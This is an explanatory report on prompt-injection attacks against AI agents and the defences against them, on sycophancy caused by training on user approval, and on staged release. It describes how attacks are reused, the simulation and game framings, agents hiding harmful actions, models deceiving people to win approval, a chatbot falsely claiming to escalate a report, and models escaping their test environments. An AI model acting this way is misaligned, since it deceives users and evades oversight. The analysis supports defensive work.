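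Websites once had a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name, and a careless programmer pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may be able to make the database return every customer's records. This is called SQL injection, and it has a reliable fix. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The command is already set, so the database treats anything in the blank as a name, even if it looks like a command.

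A language model's input has no blank that holds data separately from instructions. For this reason, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a proper fix.

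Training a model to ignore every instruction in outside text would make it much less useful. A programmer may want an agent to install software by following the manual, and an office worker may want it to do whatever a colleague asks in an email. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the user meant. The model has to infer both from text that an attacker may have written.

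### Why a low average can mislead

If each independent attempt has a chance p of success, an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% within 100 attempts. If the company cuts p to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. A tenfold cut in ordinary mistakes would prevent nine-tenths of the harm they cause, but a persistent attacker can mostly offset a tenfold cut in p by making ten times as many attempts, which a program can often do with little effort.

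Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. They were probably lower because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine. The average is 1%, but 100 attempts at every task would break only the weak one. The company is still exposed if the attacker can choose which task to attack.

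An attacker doesn't have to make all these attempts on the victim, either. Anyone can subscribe to a popular agent, practise on it and send out only the attack that worked. That attack may still fail, because the attacker doesn't know what else is in the victim's inbox or how the victim has set up the agent. But the attacker can send it to many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that the attacker never needs to target a specific user. If a million people's agents read the same email and the attack works on 1% of them, it has 10,000 victims.

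### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, which can make it look much stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences that add protective wording to the prompt. Attacks from a fixed test succeeded about 1% of the time, but attacks designed to get around the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human attackers competing for prizes also broke them.

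In a 2025 competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks the user typed directly. When the researchers then ran a selection of the attacks on each model, the attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against most models within ten attempts.

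*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with harder rules. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful with no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. For example, an agent might mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

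Attacks succeeded against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 8.5%, and participants broke it in all 37. Successes against each model grew roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of weaknesses to exploit, even in the strongest models.

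These percentages don't predict how often real attacks on agents succeed. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers usually don't. They also varied in skill, so a low percentage partly reflects bad attempts.

The competition also found that attacks can be reused, which may be more worrying. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, which presented the task as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company therefore can't assume attackers will have to start again for each product. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that companies need to train models better, limit what agents can do, and keep untrusted text from controlling them.

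### How current agents perform

Newer models resist these attacks much better. In a February 2026 test reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In Anthropic's similar test in September, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of 14 scenarios, or about 14%, with 200 attempts per scenario.

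The table gives Fable 5.1's results from that month. The added safeguards are filters that look for injected instructions. The browser test also uses a second filter that blocks potentially dangerous actions, a combination Anthropic calls auto mode.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with added safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
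| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.3%, 2.1% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.9%, 12.8% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Using a computer | 200 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.6%, 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

The two coding tests used the same model and the same 40 scenarios. The success rate rose from 9% to 57% because Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. In the second test, the filter stopped more than three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it fully protected only two more scenarios. This is why a company should look at both the third column, which shows how much work the attacker has to do, and the last, which shows whether the attacker eventually succeeds.

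One safeguard may have made the coding results worse. To prevent misuse, Anthropic filters out requests that look like hacking and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That model answered about 64% of the requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack was on it. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This isn't a clean comparison of the models, because the two groups of requests may have differed in difficulty, but the filter seems to have left honest users with a weaker defence.

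The perfect browsing result doesn't show how well Fable 5.1 and its filters would resist attackers who adapt to them, because Anthropic reused attacks it had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns that tests with fixed attacks can give a false sense of security.

OpenAI reports similar progress. In its own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also reports that in an outside test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1 on a nearly identical set of attacks. It has since released a successor, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

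Such scores go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the model's failure rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test was 2.0%. In September, after the test had gained 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The new attacks are probably the main reason for the increases, though Anthropic had also changed which of its filters were active.

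### Useful features give attackers more to gain

An attacker who takes control of a chatbot that only answers questions can do little more than mislead its user. If the chatbot can read the user's email, the attacker can search it for private information. If it can also send email, the attacker can get that information out. If it can make payments, the attacker can take money directly. An attacker can also plant a false instruction in memory that lasts between conversations, and that instruction may affect a task weeks later. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers published four attacks on agents within ten days in July 2026, with poisoned memory among the methods.

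Features also combine, so each new one can add several routes for an attack. If an agent reads ten kinds of outside material and can take ten kinds of action, there are 100 possible routes from a hidden instruction to an action. Connecting the agent to one more source gives customers one new feature but adds ten routes that the security team may have to consider.

Browsing is especially risky because an agent can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. An agent can also undermine the same-origin policy, a rule browsers have followed since 1995 that stops one website from reading another's data. The policy prevents a shopping site in one tab from reading a bank statement in the next, but an agent working across both tabs can read it because the user has access to both. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University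 of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, a malicious page could use the agent to get data from other sites.

A company can't simply remove the dangerous permissions, because they are often what customers are paying for. An agent that can't see the user's calendar or contact anyone can't arrange a meeting.

### Repairing a browser agent

Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, has a vulnerability that the company can't fully fix. Anthropic first released the extension as a research preview, then upgraded its safeguards before a later launch. It compared the two versions using an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

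Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The preview's safeguards would have reduced this only to 7.6%, while the new ones reduced it to 1.4%, so the filters improved greatly after people had started using the extension. Still, researchers broke Claude for Chrome and other products in July 2026, as Constantin reported. In Anthropic's browsing test that September, which was designed for products such as this extension, no attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on.

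Other vendors have been slower to respond to outside discoveries. In June 2026, the security firm LayerX disclosed that it could get AI browsers to reveal sensitive data by making the request look like part of a game. The affected browsers included ChatGPT Atlas and Comet (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). All six tools LayerX tested leaked data, and most of the vendors still hadn't fixed the problem six days after Mascellino's article (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*).

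No complete fix is obvious. A vendor can train its model to recognise LayerX's game, but an attacker can invent another game or use a different story. The simulation template in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, published three months earlier, relied on a similar idea. Blocking one version still helps, because unskilled attackers tend to copy published attacks, but it doesn't give the lasting protection that a database programmer gets from separating commands from data.

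### What defences cost in usefulness

Vendors can reduce the danger in several ways, but each makes the agent slower, more expensive or less capable. Attack success rates alone don't measure these drawbacks. An agent that refused every task, for example, would bring the attack success rate to zero but be worthless to customers.

The most dependable defence is to deny the agent permission to do things an attacker would want. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would be allowed. An agent reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but not open the user's files, because a stranger wouldn't be allowed to. Ordinary software can enforce the rule, so it works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. But the agent also couldn't look up a price in the company's records to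 answer a new customer's email. The Record reports that the rule's proponent acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

An agent can ask the user to confirm before it sends a message or spends money. OpenAI tested this on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without a confirmation policy and in 7.4% with one. For Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tests mostly measured carelessness by the agents, so the policy might help less against a deliberate attack.

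Confirmation also depends on people reading what they approve. Someone who has approved 20 harmless actions may approve the next without looking. A compromised agent may also describe the action misleadingly, just as the agents in the competition hid what they had done. In a safer design, ordinary software displays the actual recipient and amount, but the user still has to check them.

A filter can check incoming text for hidden instructions or outgoing actions for signs of an attack. A list of forbidden phrases is easy to get around because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction, so many companies use a second language model as the filter. According to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, a small filter model may be unable to interpret an attack disguised as a puzzle or role-play, even when the main model can. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more attacks but make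 every request slower and more expensive.

False alarms also add up over long tasks. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless page in 1,000, an agent that reads 200 pages to plan a holiday has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. If every alarm stops the task, the agent fails nearly one customer in five even when there is no attack.

Anthropic's filters against misuse reduce performance by sending some runs to an older model. In Gray Swan's September test, they did this to 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, including about half of the coding runs. The test was full of attacks, so ordinary customers should see this less often. But Anthropic says the filters will continue to block some harmless requests because it has chosen a wide safety margin.

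Developers can isolate outside text by marking it as data, which makes attacks harder but still relies on the model to follow the markings. A stronger method is to decide on the agent's steps before it reads anything from outside. If a user asks an agent to pay this month's plumbing bill, the software could fix the plan in advance: find the bill, read the amount and pay the plumber's saved account. A hidden instruction in the bill could still change the amount, but it couldn't add a step that emails the user's tax return to a stranger. A spending limit would reduce the damage from a changed amount.

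Isolation works well when the steps are predictable. It fails when the user wants the agent to read something and then decide what to do, as when a colleague emails a list of jobs. A company that wants to sell a general-purpose assistant may therefore find isolation hard to accept, while a bank whose agent does only five things could adopt it without losing much.

### Why companies release agents anyway

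OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reported. David C advises organisations to treat it as a lasting risk and to distrust any product advertised as stopping it. Results such as Opus 5's support a more optimistic view. With its safeguards on, the model resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If attackers need thousands of attempts and achieve only minor things, most of them may turn to easier crimes, even though the weakness remains.

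Anthropic defends its decision to release despite its worst test results by arguing that real attackers have a harder job, because they don't know their target's exact setup and repeated attempts make detection more likely. David C similarly argues that an attacker usually has to refine an attack, so a company that logs failed actions may notice the attack before it succeeds. Both arguments are weaker when the attacker can practise elsewhere or needs to succeed against only a few of many users.

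Companies also have the usual commercial reasons to release early, and one that waited for a complete solution might wait forever. Some scientists think companies have released AI browsers too soon, according to Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*.

SQL injection is a discouraging precedent for prompt injection. It became known in the 1990s, but David C writes that it peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. Safer methods became standard only after a decade of breaches, even though a complete fix was possible. Prompt injection has no such fix, so David C suggests that organisations ask whether they could tolerate the remaining risk and, if not, consider whether to use a language model at all. The risk would be easier to tolerate in an agent that drafts replies for a person to check than in one that can pay any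 invoice it receives.

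## What happens when user approval drives training and launch decisions?

Training an AI application to please people can make it behave badly even without an attacker. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI published a detailed review of the mistake, and reporters later interviewed dozens of its employees.

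### OpenAI's own account

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so the model scored higher in training for the kind of answer users tended to like. OpenAI considers this signal useful in many cases, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

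The new version did more than flatter people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in its A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the launch process. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the evaluations and A/B test despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

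The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick fix. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the company deleted an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. On Monday, April 28, it began the day-long rollback. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on Tuesday that free users were back on the old version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day, Fortune reported.

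The deleted instruction may itself have contributed to the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a launch, give more weight to hands-on testers, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more carefully whether models followed its published rules. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before launch, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

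There is good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a sycophancy score that the company used both as a reward signal in training and as a test. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users. In October, OpenAI added tests for problems such as emotional reliance. It also reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut inadequate responses by 65% to 80%.

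Outsiders can't check the other promises as easily. They can read a published test score, but they can't see how much weight managers gave to a tester's unease or whether a behaviour problem kept a version from being released.

### What reporters added

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. They said that the April update, which staff called HH, was one of a handful of candidates OpenAI had tested with users. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, this return rate had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

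OpenAI and its employees gave different accounts of how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that the team had thought HH seemed off, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team never recorded its concern as a formal test result. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

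The accounts also differ on how much the rollback achieved. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, GG, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which supports their account.

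The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases, some of which have led to lawsuits, can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. OpenAI says it is still unclear how large a role AI plays and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

User approval had also shaped GPT-4o long before OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal. A Wall Street Journal article reposted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reported that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People who worked on early versions said this training did little to improve its results on internal tests of science or reasoning. But the model did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where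 people vote for the better of two models' answers, and one person described a "wow" increase in daily ChatGPT users. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

### How approval comes to reward flattery

A company can't easily measure whether a chatbot's advice helps users, so it may measure their approval instead. Approval is usually a reasonable measure because people dislike wrong or useless answers, but it becomes unreliable when an unwelcome answer would help more than a pleasant one.

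Suppose that training scores each answer by adding its quality, q, to its approval, a, multiplied by a weight, w:

score = q + w·a

A user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer rates 8 for quality and 6 for approval, and a flattering one rates 5 and 7. If the total score is quality plus w times approval, the flattering answer scores higher when 5 + 7w > 8 + 6w, which means w is above 3.

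Suppose w is 2 and engineers are considering two changes that would each raise it by 0.75. Either change alone brings w to 2.75, and training still favours the frank answer. Together they bring it to 3.5, and training starts to favour flattery. Real training affects many kinds of answers and changes the model more gradually, but the example shows how a company could test each change separately, find nothing wrong, and still release a sycophantic model after combining them.

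An A/B test that measures user approval can't catch this mistake, because training rewarded the same approval. The testers at OpenAI were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

Users also often rate a response before they know how its advice will turn out. Someone can press thumbs-up seconds after ChatGPT praises their plan to resign, months before they find out whether resigning was wise. Average ratings can also hide harm to small groups. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. In an A/B test with 100,000 users, about 70 would be in this group. Even if the new version seriously harmed all of them, the average rating would barely change, and some of them might rate it highly.

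Time spent has similar weaknesses. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people who often exchanged very large numbers of messages with chatbots. Messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to be longer when the chatbot falsely claimed to be sentient. These are correlations, so the messages may not have caused the longer conversations. But a company that treats long conversations as a success could be counting some of its most worrying conversations as successes.

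### How much flattery people want

Two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether people like sycophantic chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. These participants were more likely than those who chose another version to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

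Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with one version. People who used the sycophantic version rated their conversations as more helpful than those who used the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with other people. A company that collected ratings for three weeks instead of a few seconds would still have reached the same wrong conclusion.

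*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that participants did not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot and others with one whose instructions made it more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that result was only marginally significant.

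The studies' results probably differ because their baseline chatbots did. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one from which they had removed validating language. Conlon and Schwardmann started with an ordinary chatbot, in which 62% of the arguments already supported what the user was inclined to do, and raised that share to 77%. People may enjoy some validation but tire of too much. They may also want more of it when discussing a troubled friendship than when choosing an investment.

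If so, companies that maximise approval would settle on moderate flattery rather than keep increasing it. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found that all of them favoured the user's side, with no significant trend since 2024. But the level of flattery people like best may not be the one that helps them most. The ordinary chatbot moved people with opposite inclinations closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, apparently because it gave them useful information. The more sycophantic one had no clear effect. With it, participants lost most of the ordinary chatbot's influence on their decisions, yet their usefulness ratings fell by only 0.07 points.

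### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

Models can gain approval through deception as well as sycophancy. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, October 2025) tested whether models trained to win over an audience would become less honest. In the study, two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories.

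For each product, politician or story, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the first model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the simulated audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check the messages for deception and other harms.

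The table shows the results of the second kind of training. An untrained model would win half of the contests against itself.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
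| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, usually by around one percentage point or less. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from the largest increase, in Qwen's social media posts. Llama's posts became more accurate and won more contests, so deception isn't the only way to please an audience.

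Some of the paper's other headline figures are misleading. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The election figures come from different models, with the gain in votes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen.

Lying also carried unusually little risk with the simulated audience. It saw only the two messages, so when a model made up the material of a watch case or raised a death toll, the audience could not check the claim against the original description or article. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could punish fabrication, for example by returning the product or leaving a bad review. In a second set of experiments, they described the audience by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Deceptive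 sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This closely matches the simulation and suggests that the gain in appeal was real. The test didn't measure whether people would still have preferred those descriptions after learning which claims were false. The experiments therefore suggest that training for approval can increase deception without anyone asking for it, but whether it does depends on the model, the task and what the audience can check.

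### A safer model and a "Code Orange"

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the child-safety group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October. Four employees said he told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The Journal reported that OpenAI had used the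 same label in the spring to direct more resources towards fixing sycophancy.

A company can attract users with a faster or more capable product, so a growth target doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened its safeguards. OpenAI published its new emotional reliance tests that same month. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

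But in December, Altman declared another emergency, a "code red", and told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep these signals from becoming too powerful and balanced them with expert review and extensive testing.

OpenAI also began letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". This might satisfy people who missed GPT-4o without imposing its style on everyone. But Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that many people would choose the version that flatters them, including some people it would harm.

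### Do safer versions lose users?

Usage data gave some support to Turley's concern. In *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?*, Grant reports that average time per US user in the ChatGPT app fell from 28 minutes a day on July 30, 2025, to 20.5 minutes by late October, and from 31 minutes to 18 among the youngest adults.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to GPT-5, because Google released its popular image generator, Nano Banana, a few weeks later, and other competitors also launched new features that autumn. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use* reported that fewer American users were abandoning the app, although those who stayed spent less time in it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that ChatGPT's monthly users grew by 5% between August and November, compared with about 30% for Gemini. Some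 of the decline in time spent may have been a benefit, since OpenAI had started encouraging people to take breaks during long sessions.

The 2026 figures are no clearer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI had trouble keeping subscribers. But it links OpenAI's missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains in coding and among businesses, where a warm personality probably matters less than good work. ChatGPT still reached a billion weekly users in 2026, as Conlon and Schwardmann note, up from about 800 million in late 2025. It clearly kept growing with a safer model, though it might have grown faster with a more flattering one.

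OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this was about 100,000 people, while a Journal article carried by To Vima said it could be hundreds of thousands. The percentage understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because only subscribers could use it and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, many of which aimed to save the model. Some described it as a friend, and one man said it had talked him out of suicide. People briefed on the decision said OpenAI retired the model partly because the company had found its potential for harm difficult to contain.

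In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants who didn't know which model they were using found the newer GPT-5.2 more useful and more enjoyable than GPT-4o, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use it again. This suggests that companies can make up for less flattery with better answers, at least when people want help with a decision. The study provides little evidence about people who want a companion, and the two models differed in too many ways to attribute the result to accuracy or restraint alone.

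A company could better test whether sycophancy affects how long users stay by randomly assigning them to two copies of the same model, one trained to be less sycophantic, and comparing how many in each group were still using it months later. OpenAI's early A/B tests of GPT-5 came close to this. OpenAI published how much sycophancy fell in those tests, but not whether users came back less often.

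## Does releasing early and in stages make applications safer?

OpenAI recognised that its April 2025 update was sycophantic only after all of ChatGPT's users had received it. A company could respond to such cases by testing for longer before release. It could also release early to a few people, watch how the application behaves, and expand access as it finds and fixes problems.

### The case for gradual release

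Real use reveals problems that testers didn't think to look for. In its review of the April update, OpenAI wrote that its tests wouldn't catch everything and that real-world use helped it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone. It had also learned that people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than it had seen a year earlier. A company that had kept its chatbot in the laboratory that year could not have learned this, because it would have had no users whose habits could change.

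Early failures can also do less harm. If a chatbot with 10,000 users invents a refund policy, the company can apologise to everyone it misled. The same fault would do far more damage if it first appeared in an agent that a million businesses used to issue refunds. Sam Altman argued more broadly in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives the public, institutions and lawmakers time to understand AI and adapt to it.

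A model can also cause harm before its release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from their testing environments and attacked other organisations. Two employees had warned executives months earlier, but the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The pressure to release had therefore made the testing more dangerous.

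### When early failures are not cheap

The case for gradual release assumes that early failures will be small and that the company will notice them and be able to reverse them. A company can miss failures it isn't looking for. While some ChatGPT users were having mental health crises, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company wasn't collecting the evidence that real use was producing.

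Users can report problems, but this also fails sometimes. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, the chatbot encouraged his belief that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to alert OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely told him it was escalating the conversation for internal review. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages in the transcript, so the company could have detected the problem without his help.

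The company can't reverse every failure, since a rollback doesn't restore a file that an agent has deleted. A small trial doesn't always limit the harm either, because it limits only the number of people who use the application. If one of them uses it to plan an attack, the victims may be people who have never used it.

OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no chance to decline it. The case for asking users' consent grows stronger as the possible harm increases, though asking about every minor change would be tiresome, and people would soon stop reading the requests. Users also can't consent on behalf of bystanders.

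### Trials with volunteers and limited permissions

In opt-in trials, such as those OpenAI planned after the April update, people knowingly choose to use an unfinished version. They can also explain why an answer felt wrong, which a thumbs-down doesn't do.

The drawback is that volunteers differ from ordinary users. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, a representative group of 10,000 users would include about seven people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a group of people who enjoy testing software might include fewer. Volunteers also know the product is experimental, so they may trust it less than ordinary users will.

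A company can also limit an agent's permissions at first, for example by letting it prepare payments but requiring a person to send them. If reviewers find 20 wrong payments in 10,000, the company learns the error rate before losing any money. This works only if the reviewers report mistakes instead of quietly correcting them. The company learns less about attacks, because criminals have little reason to target an agent that can't move money. If it removes the restriction after a year without incidents, it may then attract its first serious attackers.

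For models that can find security flaws, it may matter most who gets access first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between an attacker and a defender over software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from the patch once it is public. Each side attempts one step per round, and a better AI model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

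Suppose that attempts succeed 50% of the time with a new model and 20% with the old one, and that shipping a finished patch takes one round. If both sides have the new model, the attacker needs four rounds on average and the defender seven. If only the defender has it, the attacker needs ten and the defender still needs seven. Giving defenders early access therefore moves the patch from three rounds after the attack to three rounds before it, though users still have to install the patch.

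Landolt and colleagues find that releasing a model to defenders first is better than releasing it to everyone at once or withholding it from both defenders and attackers. In one real case, Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before Anthropic released the model publicly.

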